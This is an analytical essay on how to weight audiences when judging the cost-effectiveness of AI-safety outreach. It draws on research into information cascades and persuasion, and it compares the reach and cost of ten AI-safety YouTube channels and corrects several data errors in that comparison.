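Suppose an ordinary viewer has 3 people she might tell about a video and a 10% chance of telling each, and that hearing about it from her does half as much as watching it. Her reach adds 0.15 of a viewer, so she is worth 1.15 in total. An opinion leader with 14 people to tell and a 30% chance of telling each adds 2.1 and is worth 3.1. Her weight relative to the ordinary viewer is about 2.7. If their friends pass the message on in turn, at the ordinary viewer's rate, the weight rises only to about 3. (The chances and effects are invented.)

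The result depends on who the friends are. If the opinion leader works in AI safety and so do all her friends, telling them changes almost nothing. If one friend advises a minister, her conversation with that friend might be worth more than all the others.

An evaluator can also count the people a viewer reaches twice. If a viewer sends a link to ten friends and four of them watch, those four views are already in the view count. Raising the sender's weight because she shared the link would count them again. Her weight should reflect only what she passes on in ways that don't produce views, such as what she tells people over dinner.

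### How far messages travel

Most messages don't travel far. *Everyone's an Influencer* (Bakshy, Hofman and colleagues, 2011) followed 74 million cascades on Twitter over two months in 2009. A cascade consists of one user's post of a link and all the reposts traceable to it. The average cascade contained 1.14 posts, including the original, and the median was 1. If reposts were as likely as originals to be reposted, each post led to about 0.12 reposts on average.

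That figure could be too high, because people who follow each other have similar interests and may find the same link independently. It also leaves out everyone who read the link and talked about it elsewhere.

Sharing seems to bring in few YouTube viewers too. *AI 2027*, the first long video from 80,000 Hours' channel AI in Context, had 8.9 million views by late 2025, but only 4% of its traffic came from outside YouTube. People shared the next one, *MechaHitler*, less in group chats and on social media, and 1.1% of its traffic came from outside YouTube.

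It is also hard to predict whose posts will spread. Bakshy and colleagues used 1.6 million users' activity in one month to predict how far their links would spread in the next. The only useful predictors were how many followers a user had and how often those followers had reposted the user's links before. The predictions were almost exactly right on average for groups of similar users, but they explained only 34% of the variation among individuals. Users with many followers and frequent past reposts started most of the large cascades, but most such users didn't start any. Asking people to rate how interesting the links were didn't improve the predictions.

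Video makers have had similar surprises. 80,000 Hours expected *AI 2027* to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Drew Spartz told an audience of creators about a video of his that flopped at first, then reached 10 million views after he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder". His subscribers were presumably much the same before and after the change. A large following is therefore a reason to give a group of people a higher weight on average, but it doesn't reliably predict how much any one of them will do for a particular video.

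### Who starts large cascades

Perhaps well-connected viewers deserve a high weight because they occasionally start an idea spreading to a huge number of people. Watts and Dodds tested whether this happens in simulated populations of 10,000 people. Each person influenced a random set of others, and adopted an idea once a large enough share of the people who influenced them had adopted it (18% on average in the main example). Watts and Dodds gave the idea to one person, counted how many others eventually adopted it, and compared the results for starters from the most influential 10% with those for average starters.

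Watts and Dodds found that when people influenced three others on average, someone in the top 10% influenced about six, but the cascades she started were barely larger than an average person's. In that case, a weight proportional to contacts would have been about twice as high as it should have been. Cascade size depended far more on whether the population had enough people who would adopt the idea after seeing a single contact do so. Almost anyone could start a large cascade if there were enough of these people, and nobody could otherwise. Watts and Dodds compared this to forest fires, whose size people don't attribute to the spark.

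They did find exceptions. In one version of the model, the most influential person could reach 119 others directly instead of 12. When conditions were only just good enough for large cascades, the top 10% had about six times as many direct contacts as average but started cascades more than ten times as large. In another version, ideas spread like a disease, with every contact carrying the same risk of infection, and the top 10% always had a smaller advantage than their number of contacts would suggest. In some populations made up of close-knit groups, they started smaller cascades than average people, because their contacts tended to be well connected too and, in the model, well-connected people are harder to persuade.

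Watts and Dodds used simulations, and they say that only evidence about real influence can settle the question. Their results also apply mainly to ideas that can spread widely, and few of the links on Twitter spread widely. When a cascade stays small, its size depends mostly on how many people the starter influences directly, so the simple estimate of reach is a reasonable guide. They also excluded media figures such as Oprah Winfrey, so their results don't count against sponsoring a popular YouTube channel.

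### A few more people at random

Even if a well-connected person would spread a message further, finding her costs money. In *Just a Few Seeds More*, Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi (2018) asked how many extra "seeds", the people who hear a message first, would be needed to spread it as far if they were picked at random instead of carefully chosen.

In their simplest example, one person in a town knows everybody, and everyone else knows only that person. Anyone who hears the message has a 50% chance of telling each contact. If an organiser tells the well-connected person, about half the town hears it. If she tells five random people instead, there is a 97% chance that at least one of them tells the well-connected person, who then tells about half the town. Telling five random people works almost as well because someone with many contacts is easy to reach through them.

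Something similar happened in more realistic networks:

- In a simulated network of 1,000 people where each informed person told 1.5 others on average, seven random seeds achieved 95% of what five perfect ones did. Akbarpour and colleagues chose the five knowing in advance who would talk to whom, which no real organiser could.
- In a piece of the Facebook network with nearly 4,000 users, 10 random seeds reached more people than 11 highly connected ones, given a 5% chance of telling each contact. The connected users probably had many contacts in common.

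By comparison, mapping the social networks of 120 Indian villages would cost about $190,000 and take more than eight months.

The result holds when each informed person tells more than one other on average, and the Twitter figure of 0.12 is far below that. In the version published in 2025, Akbarpour and colleagues conclude that either choosing a few more seeds at random does better than choosing the best ones, or even the best ones don't spread the message far. The second is probably true of most AI outreach. In that case, a well-chosen sharer may still do better than a random one, but an evaluator who needs a million people to hear the message should pay to reach them directly.

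Random seeding also does worse when the message has little time to spread. In simulations of Indian villages where the message could travel only one or two steps, random seeding needed 3 to 13 extra people to do as well. It can also fail badly when people need to hear from several contacts before they act. Jackson and Storms (2017) simulated this in *Behavioral Communities and the Atomic Structure of Networks* and found that random seeds achieved about 50% of the best possible spread, while seeds chosen using the network's groups achieved about 80%.

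One friend's message may be enough to get someone to open a link, but joining a protest or changing careers may take encouragement from several friends. A hundred viewers in one university department could therefore produce more recruits than a hundred viewers scattered across a country, even if all of them are equally influential and responsive.

Celebrities with many separate followers don't provide that kind of encouragement. In *The Influence “Paradox”* (Hsiao and Christakis, 2026), each of 100 simulated people adopted a behaviour once 15% of their contacts had. When the ten best-connected people started it, everyone adopted it in a random network, but only slightly more than half did in a network where a few people had most of the ties.

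Hsiao and Christakis found some support for this in an earlier trial in Honduras that encouraged villagers to redeem tickets for chlorine to purify water or for multivitamins. When the best-connected villagers heard about the chlorine first, fewer people took it up in villages where ties were more concentrated. There was no such pattern for the vitamins, which were more popular to begin with. But each comparison involved only nine villages, so other differences between the villages could explain the result.

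### Buying a broadcaster's audience

A paid collaboration buys access to an audience the creator already has, so its reach doesn't depend on anyone deciding to share. One of ControlAI's paid collaborations with a YouTube creator got about 200 times as many views as all the videos on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026. The views fully reflect the creator's popularity, so the evaluator should weight the people who watched and give no extra credit for the creator's fame.

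ControlAI sponsored an episode about AI on SciShow, the show of science writer and YouTube star Hank Green, and it got 1.8 million views. Green also liked *MechaHitler* so much that he recommended it in an unpaid post on his channel and urged his followers to watch it twice. He hadn't recommended anyone else's channel there in the previous year. 80,000 Hours saw no noticeable effect on views and no visible jump in subscribers, but the post may have brought some in, since many people said they had subscribed because of him.

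The post may still have had some effect. *MechaHitler* had 2.7 million views by late 2025, so an extra 50,000, less than 2% of the total, could easily have gone unnoticed. But the difference from the SciShow episode is very large. Followers who saw the post had to stop what they were doing and open an unfamiliar channel, while SciShow's viewers got the sponsored episode from a show they already watched.

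Whether a funder should pay one famous creator or many obscure ones depends partly on the cost of arranging each deal. Bakshy and colleagues estimated the best value on Twitter by assuming that users charge one cent per follower for a post and that finding and signing up each user costs a fixed amount. With no fixed cost, the least influential users, who had about 14 followers, produced more than fifteen times as much reposting per dollar as the most influential. Fairly ordinary users were still the best value when the fixed cost was $100, but the most influential users were the best value when it was $1,000.

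At one cent per follower, a user with 14 followers charges 14 cents and one with 100,000 charges $1,000. Adding $1,000 to each raises the costs to $1,000.14 and $2,000, so the second user costs only about twice as much for about 7,000 times as many followers. Bakshy and colleagues warned that other prices could lead to different conclusions. They had also observed links that users chose to post, and paid posts may spread differently.

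Sponsoring videos about AI risk is probably closer to the $1,000 case, because someone has to find the creator, explain the subject and agree on the video's content. Suppose this work costs $1,000 in staff time and creators charge $50 per thousand views (both figures are invented). A video with 10,000 views then costs $150 per thousand views, and one with a million views costs $51 per thousand.

Funders can reduce the fixed cost by dealing with many creators at once. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks and required 60% of their posts to be about AI's effects on society. One fellow, Janet Oganah, makes TikTok videos about AI and work for an audience that is about 70% women and includes viewers in East Africa and the African diaspora. She thinks her viewers might not otherwise hear from people in AI safety. If she is right, her channel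 reaches people whom another popular science channel would miss. Two science channels with the same viewers would reach fewer new people than their combined views suggest, as the well-connected Facebook users did.

A sponsored broadcaster also doesn't have to agree with the message. Green said he leans toward thinking it's "silly to think AI would kill us". An opinion leader in Katz and Lazarsfeld's sense would be very unlikely to urge her friends to worry about something she considered silly.

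Still, Green has done unsponsored interviews with Senator Sanders and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about extinction from AI. Nobody has shown that outreach to Green led to those interviews, but such an interview could be worth as much as a sponsored episode. If an advocate thinks that sending him a video has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to an episode with 1.8 million views, the 1,800 expected views are worth $90 at $50 per thousand. That clearly justifies sending him a link, but not making a video in the hope that he sees it.

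## How far influential audiences respond, and in which direction

A person's money, career, political power and reach determine how much she could do about AI if she acted on a message. But she may not act, and influential people may be especially hard to persuade.

### Are influential people harder to persuade?

The best-known evidence comes from Aral and Walker (2012), *Identifying Influential and Susceptible Members of Social Networks*, which tracked a Facebook app for film fans for 44 days. When someone used the app, for example to rate a film, it notified a random selection of their friends. The app sent 41,686 notifications on behalf of 7,730 users, and 976 of their friends adopted it. The random selection allowed Aral and Walker to separate the effect of the notifications from friends' tendency to like the same things.

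"Identifying Influential and Susceptible Members of Social Networks" (Aral and Walker, 2012) estimated how much people influenced their friends, and how susceptible they were to notifications, based on their age, sex and relationship status. It then used these estimates to score 12 million Facebook users on both traits. Highly influential users tended not to be susceptible, and almost nobody scored high on both.

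Lower responsiveness among influential people could undermine audience weights, but in these data the pattern isn't strong enough to do so. People over 31 had 51% more influence than people under 18. After a notification, they took up the app at an 18% lower rate than people who hadn't given their age. If under-18s responded at the same rate as people who hadn't given their age, the product of influence and responsiveness would still be about 24% higher for the over-31s (1.51 × 0.82 = 1.24). Men were both more influential than women and slightly more responsive.

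The experiment is also weak evidence about senators. A 35-year-old single woman who runs a government department would get the same scores as any other 35-year-old single woman, and "influence" here means getting a friend to install a film app. Aral and Walker concluded that it might be worth approaching influential people directly, because such people are unlikely to adopt a product through their friends.

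Aral and Dhillon (2018) simulated how a behaviour would spread through twelve networks if influence and susceptibility varied between people as experiments suggest. The best people to start with were less well connected than those picked by standard methods, and the two selections overlapped by only 19.8% on average. An evaluator who weights people by their number of contacts could therefore favour mostly the wrong people. But Aral and Dhillon judged both selections by their own models of influence, so the result depends on how accurate those models are.

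Other evidence points the opposite way. *The Susceptibility Paradox in Online Social Influence* (2024) analysed Twitter discussions of politics and public health and found that users' friends were generally more susceptible to influence than the users themselves. People with many connections appear on many friend lists, so one possible explanation is that well-connected people are more susceptible than average. The study did not randomise messages, so it is weaker evidence about cause and effect than the Facebook experiment.

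People may gain influence partly by seeming hard to influence. According to *The positive effect of not following others on social media*, users get more likes and reposts when they follow few other people, partly because this makes them look independent. If so, a public figure could lose influence by visibly changing her mind, and she may respond better to a private conversation than to a public appeal. Powerful people can be responsive. Of the British politicians who met privately with ControlAI and weren't yet supporters, nearly half signed its statement afterward.

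### Audiences that have heard it before

How much people have already heard about AI risk may matter more than how powerful they are. In March 2026, about 180 people came to a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its co-author Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments.

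Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked audience members before and after the event how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

The change was smaller than it sounds. People picked one of seven ranges, and the median moved up by a single range. The average estimate rose by only 6 percentage points, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. Those who already knew the subject moved least:

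| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

People more familiar with the subject tended to change their estimates less (the correlation was −0.38). All the groups started with similar estimates, so the more familiar people had no less room to move. They had presumably heard most of the arguments before. If outreach were judged only by changes of opinion, someone who knew a great deal about the subject would need four times a newcomer's influence to deserve the same weight.

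These numbers are only rough evidence. The audience chose to attend an event with an alarming title, and it was already far more worried than AI researchers, whose median answer to a similar question in 2023 was 5%. Soares was measuring reactions to his own talk and had no control group, such as people who answered the questions before and after an unrelated lecture. Some of the change could therefore come from pressure to agree with the speaker. That pressure would also affect people already familiar with the topic, so the gap between them and newcomers is probably more reliable than the overall increase. The drop among experts comes from only two people.

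The survey didn't measure influence. A senator who has never thought about extinction from AI might respond as other newcomers do, while an unknown programmer who has read about it for ten years might not respond at all. So low responsiveness among experts is no reason to give powerful newcomers a low weight.

Awareness of AI extinction risk is still far from universal among the general public. The Existential Risk Observatory asks Americans to name three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. According to its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* (2026), 7% named AI in December 2022. That share had risen to 24% by December 2025 and is now 34%. The measure is rough, since the Observatory warns that some respondents don't take its questions seriously, but the upward trend is fairly clear.

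The same trend reduces the credit that outreach should get, because a video may only inform people sooner if they would have heard about the risk a few months later anyway. If 76% of people were unaware in December and 66% are now, about one in eight of the unaware found out in less than a year. The Observatory suspects that rapid progress in AI and this summer's incidents were responsible.

Regular viewers of AI safety videos become saturated much earlier. Trazzi's *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025) suggests, from conversations with such viewers, that they tend to subscribe to all the channels. If so, five videos about the same scenario will reach many of the same people. Some repetition still helps, though. Trazzi heard a podcast about the *AI 2027* scenario, read the original and watched two videos, and felt he understood it better each time.

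### The public, policymakers and company staff

Effective altruists often compare causes by their scale, their neglectedness (how little other people are already doing) and their tractability (how much extra effort would achieve). The same criteria can be used to compare audiences. As of 2026, a reasonable set of ratings might look like this:

| Audience | Scale | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
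| General public | High, but mostly through its effect on policymakers | High | Uncertain, because informing people is easy but may not change outcomes |
| Policymakers | High and direct | Medium | Medium to high for those who can get a meeting |
| AI company staff | Very high per person | Low | Low for outreach that only informs |

These ratings are judgements, and they don't convert directly into audience weights. The public's scale rating is high because the public is so large, while the rating for company staff is per person. Audience weights need a per-person figure for every audience. Neglectedness and tractability also overlap, since people who have heard the arguments many times are harder to persuade. An evaluator who multiplied the three ratings would therefore count saturation twice.

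The low rating for company staff rests on the claim that they already know the arguments and that commercial and competitive incentives hold them back. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe but expects that speaking out would cost her $1,000,000 in future earnings. An excellent video raises her estimate to 22%, and she still says nothing. Then fifty colleagues offer to speak out with her, and she now expects to lose only $50,000. She may well agree, though she has learned nothing new about AI. (The numbers are invented.)

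If the claim is true, staff should get very little weight in evaluating introductory videos, but perhaps a lot in evaluating outreach that makes acting easier, such as an offer of legal advice or another job. Incentives don't hold everyone back, since Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. One resignation is weak evidence of how staff respond on average, and nobody has shown that outreach prompted it. Still, if Wiblin is right about how much the resignation influenced Congress, even a small chance of prompting another could be valuable.

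Competition can also limit what company staff could achieve if they acted. A chief executive who accepts every argument may still believe that slowing down would only let a rival take the lead. In that case she has less influence over AI than her job title suggests, and people who could bind all the companies at once, such as legislators, deserve more weight.

### Changing minds and prompting action

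Outreach groups usually measure opinions, because surveys are cheap and actions are hard to track. The Observatory's 22% conversion rate, for example, is the share of people who, after seeing an article or video, add AI to their list of three possible causes of extinction or move it higher, and whose change lasts.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* (2023) measured the immediate effect of seven news items, each shown to 50 Americans. Awareness rose in 52% of those who read a piece from The Economist and in about 30% of those who saw one from Fox News. More than 80% of the Economist group expressed some trust in the outlet, compared with about 58% of the Fox News group. These results fit the idea that people respond better to sources they trust, but the items also differed in content. With only 50 people per item, each percentage could easily be off by 13 or 14 points.

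The 22% also shouldn't be applied to everyone who comes across an article. The Observatory recruited participants through a survey platform, and they presumably paid more attention than someone scrolling past a headline. This survey had no control group either, and participants who had just read about extinction from AI almost certainly knew what it was about.

A more basic problem with using the conversion rate to set audience weights is that it misses any effect on people who already put AI at the top of their list. A minister who already does so would count as unconverted even if she read an article and ordered an inquiry the next day.

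Recent experiments suggest that changing opinions and prompting actions are quite different tasks. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 14,779 British adults talked with AI chatbots for about seven minutes, either about a real petition, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, or about something neutral. Those who discussed the petition were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign it in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second.

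The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most weren't the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signatures was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Both samples are too small to rule out a fairly strong relationship. The results for chatbots told to provide information about the issue are better evidence that the two effects work differently. In the first experiment, these chatbots shifted support for the petition almost three times as much as the others, but increased signatures by about the same amount. In the second, the information strategy was among the best at changing opinions and the worst of the eight at getting signatures.

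In an exploratory analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues also found that opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had. So an audience can still respond to a request even when more arguments would barely change its opinions.

This could reverse the conclusion from the Harvard survey. Suppose a video raises newcomers' estimates of the risk by 12 points and familiar viewers' by 3, but raises the chance of writing to a legislator by 0.1 points among newcomers and 0.4 among familiar viewers (the last two figures are invented). If both groups are equally influential, a newcomer should count four times as much as a familiar viewer when the evaluator measures changes in opinion, but only a quarter as much when she measures letters.

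The experiments' results may not carry over to AI outreach. The participants were in a paid survey, so the chatbots had their attention, and signing a petition takes much less effort than changing careers. A video, unlike a chatbot, also can't answer a viewer's objections. But the experiments are a strong reason not to treat a change in opinion as a fixed fraction of an action.

### Counting actions per view

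Trazzi proposed putting actions directly into the formula:

Quality-adjusted views = views × Qa × Qf × Qm × successful calls to action per view

Trazzi's main example is the Siliconversations video, which led to 2,000 emails, or at least 2.5 per 100 views. Even if the Rational Animations collaboration had led to as many, its 1.4 million views would put it at only 0.14 per 100, so the smaller video led to at least 17 times as many emails per view. Trazzi credits the creator's relentlessness, whereas many creators talk about AI risk in general and leave a link in the description.

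Counting actions is a clear improvement when the outreach asks for something specific. But Trazzi's formula counts responsiveness twice if the audience weight already includes it. Suppose students are as influential as random viewers but twice as likely to send the email. Their responsiveness gives them a Qa of 2 and also doubles their emails per view, so the formula gives each student's view four times the weight of a random viewer's, when it should be twice. An evaluator who multiplies by actions per view should use a Qa that measures only influence, and leave out of Qf anything that works by making viewers more likely to act.

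An evaluator has to decide what an action is worth. At the rate lgonza reported for ControlAI's subscribers, 2,000 emails would yield one or two politicians' signatures. A video that led to no emails but produced one good safety researcher could easily be worth more. Trazzi acknowledges this problem, noting that a video may be the first step in a career change that takes years.

Counts of actions per view are especially likely to miss what influential viewers do. A legislator's aide who watches a video doesn't need a tool for emailing legislators. She might mention the video to her boss or draft an amendment, and the creator would never find out. Actions per view therefore work best for comparing videos that ask similar audiences to do the same thing.

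### When a powerful listener wants to race

A powerful person who takes the message seriously could do something harmful, which would be worse than not responding. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, has described how this might happen. An advocate tries to convince someone that AI could soon be extremely powerful and that building it carelessly could be disastrous for everyone. The first idea is easier to understand, so the listener accepts it before she has absorbed the second, and decides that her own country or company must build powerful AI first.

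Karnofsky worries most about people in and around government, particularly in national security, because he thinks they focus on staying ahead of other countries. Calling a technology dangerous also suggests that it is powerful, so vague warnings don't solve this problem. He would rather stress that AI could turn on whoever builds it, which gives listeners less reason to want to build it first. He also prefers repeated conversations to viral messages, and wants listeners to understand the argument well enough to defend it in a detailed discussion.

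Karnofsky says he has seen this happen in several significant cases but declines to name them, so readers can't check them. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave a public example in February 2023, when he wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

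Altman may have been needling a critic, and someone would probably have founded companies like these anyway. The founders also took some of the warnings seriously, so the effect wasn't purely harmful by Yudkowsky's standards. But if Altman was even partly right, some of the most consequential people AI safety outreach has reached responded by building the technology.

An audience weight can include such responses if the evaluator subtracts the chance that a message leads someone to race from the chance that it makes her more cautious. Here is an invented example in which a racing response does as much harm as a cautious one does good:

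| Audience | Influence | Chance of a cautious response | Chance of a racing response | Expected effect per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General viewers | 1 | 0.2% | 0.1% | +0.001 |
| Security officials | 5,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | −5 |

The officials should have a weight of −5,000 relative to general viewers. If 100,000 general viewers and 30 officials each watch for one minute, the viewers contribute +100 and the officials −150. The total is −50, so the video does more harm than good. An evaluator who gave the officials a weight of +5,000 because they are influential would get a total of +250 and might pay to reach more officials.

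Racing to build AI may also do more harm than caution does good, because one government that speeds up can push others to follow. If a racing response does three times as much harm as a cautious response does good, outreach does net harm when more than a quarter of the responses are racing ones.

Often the evaluator won't know whether an audience's response will help or harm. If she gives a 60% chance that the officials' effect is +5 per minute and a 40% chance that it is −5, the expected effect is +1 and their weight falls from 5,000 to 1,000. At even odds, it falls to zero. Abramovitch's advice to ignore negative weights is reasonable for most YouTube audiences but would be reckless for briefings of defence ministers.

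Existing surveys would mostly miss this problem. If someone reads an article, adds AI to her list of extinction risks and decides that her country must win the race, they count her as a successful conversion. An advocate could test a briefing on former officials before it reaches a minister, asking them both before and after the briefing whether their country should develop advanced AI faster or more slowly. If the briefing makes more of them answer "faster", the advocate should rewrite it.

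## How the choice of weights changes the ranking

The choice of audience weights matters only if it would move money from one piece of outreach to another. Abramovitch and Chen's 2025 comparison of ten channels makes it possible to check this, because commenters soon recalculated the results in several ways.

### Ten channels in four orders

Michael Dickens ranked the channels by views per dollar and by the geometric mean of views and viewer-minutes per dollar (the square root of their product). The minutes below are approximate because they are calculated backwards from his averages. The figures exclude the corrections that creators sent in afterwards.

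| Channel | Viewer-minutes per dollar | Views per dollar | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in Context | 1st (350) | 2nd (36) | 1st |
| AI Species | 2nd (340) | 3rd (35) | 2nd |
| Cognitive Revolution | 3rd (240) | 5th (23) | 4th |
| FLI podcast | 4th (170) | 3rd (35) | 3rd |
| The AI Risk Network | 5th (140) | 6th (8) | 6th |
| The Inside View (Trazzi's YouTube channel) | 6th (60) | 7th (7) | 7th |
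| Robert Miles | 7th (32) | 7th (7) | 8th |
| Rational Animations | 8th (30) | 9th (5) | 9th |
| Doom Debates | 9th (about 20) | 10th (1) | 10th |
| Trazzi's TikTok | 9th (18) | 1st (217) | 5th |

Trazzi's TikTok clips go from joint last to first, because they are cheap and very short. No other channel moves by more than two places.

Quality weights change more. By QAVM per dollar, which multiplies viewer-minutes by weights for the audience, the fidelity of the message and its alignment, Abramovitch found that the best results came from AI Species and Cognitive Revolution, which both earn money, and from well-produced videos of 5 to 30 minutes. Trazzi's complaints about his own scores reveal the combined weights of four channels:

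| Channel | Combined weight | Viewer-minutes per dollar | QAVM per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Revolution | 2.4 | 240 | 580 |
| Robert Miles | 12 | 32 | 380 |
| The Inside View | 0.2 | 60 | 12 |
| Trazzi's TikTok | 0.1 | 18 | 2 |

The top two exceed the 150 to 300 that Abramovitch gave for good channels, perhaps because he updated his spreadsheet as data came in. Without weights, The Inside View produces almost twice as much per dollar as Miles, but with them Miles produces about 30 times as much.

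Fidelity and alignment probably account for more of that reversal than audience does. Miles's combined weight is 120 times that of the TikTok clips. His audience weight is 12 against their 2, a factor of 6, while fidelity contributes a factor of 10 and alignment a factor of 2. Trazzi was therefore right to object when Abramovitch told him that the weights depended mostly on audience quality.

Rational Animations comes eighth with or without the quality weights. Abramovitch attributes this to the channel having spent more than all the others combined. He first estimated that it had spent about $3.5 million, and the channel then told him it was $4.4 million.

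### Is the hundredth minute worth as much as the first?

Dickens preferred other measures because he suspected that the hundredth minute someone watches matters far less than the first. For a similar reason, Jeff Kaufman preferred 100 million two-minute views to 4 million hour-long ones. Abramovitch wasn't sure about that choice, but he would take 5 or 6 million people watching for an hour over the 100 million two-minute views.

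Kaufman's preference implies that an hour-long view is worth less than 25 two-minute views, and Abramovitch's implies that it is worth more than about 17 to 20, so someone who values it at 22 can agree with both. The QAVM formula values it at 30, which somewhat overvalues long videos by either man's standard.

Dickens's disagreement is much larger. Taking the geometric mean of views and viewer-minutes values each view by the square root of its length, so an hour-long view is worth only about 5.5 two-minute views. He also said a logarithm felt about right to him. If a view is worth the logarithm of one plus the minutes watched, an hour-long view is worth fewer than four two-minute views.

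Whether Trazzi's clips are better value than AI in Context depends on this disagreement. The clips get about six times as many views per dollar, so AI in Context is better value if one of its views is worth more than about six clip views. With Trazzi's corrected watch time, a view of AI in Context lasts about 13 times as long as a view of a clip. If value is proportional to time, it is worth about 13 clip views. If the value of each extra minute falls off as slowly as Abramovitch's preference suggests, it is worth at least 8 or so. If value grows with the square root of time, it is worth fewer than 4, and the clips are better value.

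Abramovitch doubted that very short clips lead to action, and noted that people often engage with effective altruism for one to three years before they make a big career change. That is a good reason to doubt that one clip changes a career. But a clip could start that engagement, and another commenter argued that a clip's main value is that the platform then shows the viewer more videos on the subject.

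Trazzi's most popular clip had 1.4 million views. About 15.5% of viewers watched to the end, and 11,000 people followed his account, or 0.8% of views. According to 80,000 Hours, the long video *AI 2027* gained AI in Context about 197,000 subscribers from 8.9 million views, or 2.2% of views. Measured by followers gained per view, one view of the long video is worth about three views of the clip, and at that weight the clips are better value. But one clip and one video are too little evidence for that conclusion, and following someone on TikTok may mean very little.

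The data also can't show how many minutes each person has watched in total. A hundred viewer-minutes could come from fifty newcomers or from one fan who has seen every video. Dickens suggested giving less credit for views from existing subscribers, which would lower the scores of channels with loyal audiences.

### Audience weights compared with data errors

Abramovitch's audience weights range from about 2 to 12, so replacing one with another can change a channel's result by at most a factor of 6. Without Miles, the highest weight is 6 and the largest possible change is a factor of 3. Several errors in the underlying data were bigger than that.

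Abramovitch estimated the watch time of Trazzi's TikTok clips from their views, their average length and an assumed share watched. Trazzi added up the actual watch time and got 4.15 million minutes between 15 June and 10 September. Using Abramovitch's cost figure of $26,000, that raises the result from 18 viewer-minutes per dollar to 160. The clips rise from joint last to about fifth by viewer-minutes, and from fifth to first by geometric mean.

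They would still score poorly on QAVM, since a combined weight of 0.1 reduces 160 to 16. Trazzi proposed a combined weight of about 1, which would leave it at about 160. Most of his increase came from raising fidelity from 0.1 to 0.45, while he raised the audience weight only from 2 to 3. He had first set fidelity at 0.9, but Neel Nanda doubted that people scrolling through an endless feed engage properly with what they see. Trazzi halved the figure after comparing it with the scores of other channels.

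Trazzi also gave a figure of 389 QAVM per dollar from a different calculation, which matches 4.15 million minutes, a cost of $8,000 and a combined weight of 0.75. He contrasted it with the 18 in Abramovitch's results, but that figure was for unweighted viewer-minutes, so the gap reflects a data error and a lower cost as well as the new weights.

Abramovitch credited Robert Miles with 31.6 million viewer-minutes at a cost of $1 million. Miles's own figures for his channel and his Computerphile appearances add up to about 144 million, 4.5 times as many. He put his grants at about $300,000, a figure he got from an AI research tool and found surprisingly low. Together, these changes would make him 14.8 times as cost-effective as Abramovitch estimated, or 12.5 times if his earliest videos, which he made without funding, don't count.

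The correction to the minutes seems sound, but the correction to the cost is doubtful. Chen explained that the $1 million was meant to include Miles's unpaid time, valued at $100,000 a year for ten years. Counting only grants would give Miles an advantage that Abramovitch denied to Trazzi. Neither cost figure includes the money spent making the Computerphile videos.

If the cost stays at $1 million, Miles gets about 144 viewer-minutes per dollar and 1,700 QAVM. If his audience weight were cut from 12 to 4, the weight for Rational Animations, he would still get about 575 QAVM, level with Cognitive Revolution. His place near the top therefore depends more on the corrected minutes than on the disputed weight.

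For the FLI podcast, Abramovitch's script counted all 17 million views on FLI's channel. Trazzi pointed out that about 12 million of them came from three videos about autonomous weapons and nuclear war, and that the podcast had about 1 million. If the $500,000 cost covers only the podcast, its views per dollar fall from 35 to 2, and it drops from joint third to ninth. Abramovitch agreed that this estimate had a wide margin of error.

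Podcasts may also have benefited from Abramovitch's default assumption that viewers watch 33% of a video, whatever its length. Trazzi said people watched about 40% of a good 12-minute video of his, but only 12% of his most popular podcasts. If other podcasts are similar, the assumption nearly triples their estimated viewer-minutes.

An evaluator comparing YouTube channels should therefore get the creators' watch data and financial accounts before spending much time on whether an audience's weight should be 4 or 6. Creators can settle a dispute about watch time in an afternoon. This advice doesn't apply to comparisons with outreach to lawmakers, whose weights could be thousands of times higher than a typical viewer's.

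### When the snapshot was taken

AI in Context's first place rested on a single successful video, so the ranking could mislead even if the data are accurate. Dickens suggested adjusting the scores of channels with few videos, because one hit is weak evidence that the next video will succeed. Chana Messinger, who runs 80,000 Hours' video programme, agreed that people should expect later videos to do less well.

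They were right. By the end of 2025, *AI 2027* had 1.4 million watch hours, and 80,000 Hours had raised its estimate of the video's cost from $126,000 to about $160,000. This works out to 525 viewer-minutes per dollar, about 50% more than in September. *MechaHitler* cost about $174,000 and had 419,000 watch hours, or 144 viewer-minutes per dollar. On its own, it would have ranked about fifth in the original comparison.

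The host of Doom Debates, which did badly on every measure, also objected. He said that comparing a new show's first year with an older show's first ten penalises anything that takes time to grow, and that most of his show's expected value came from the chance that it would become very influential. Abramovitch preferred to score past results, because every creator could make a case for future growth. That rule is reasonable for a public ranking, but a funder deciding whether to back a young show still has to forecast its growth, preferably without relying on the host's own estimate.

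### Leaving out Dwarkesh Patel

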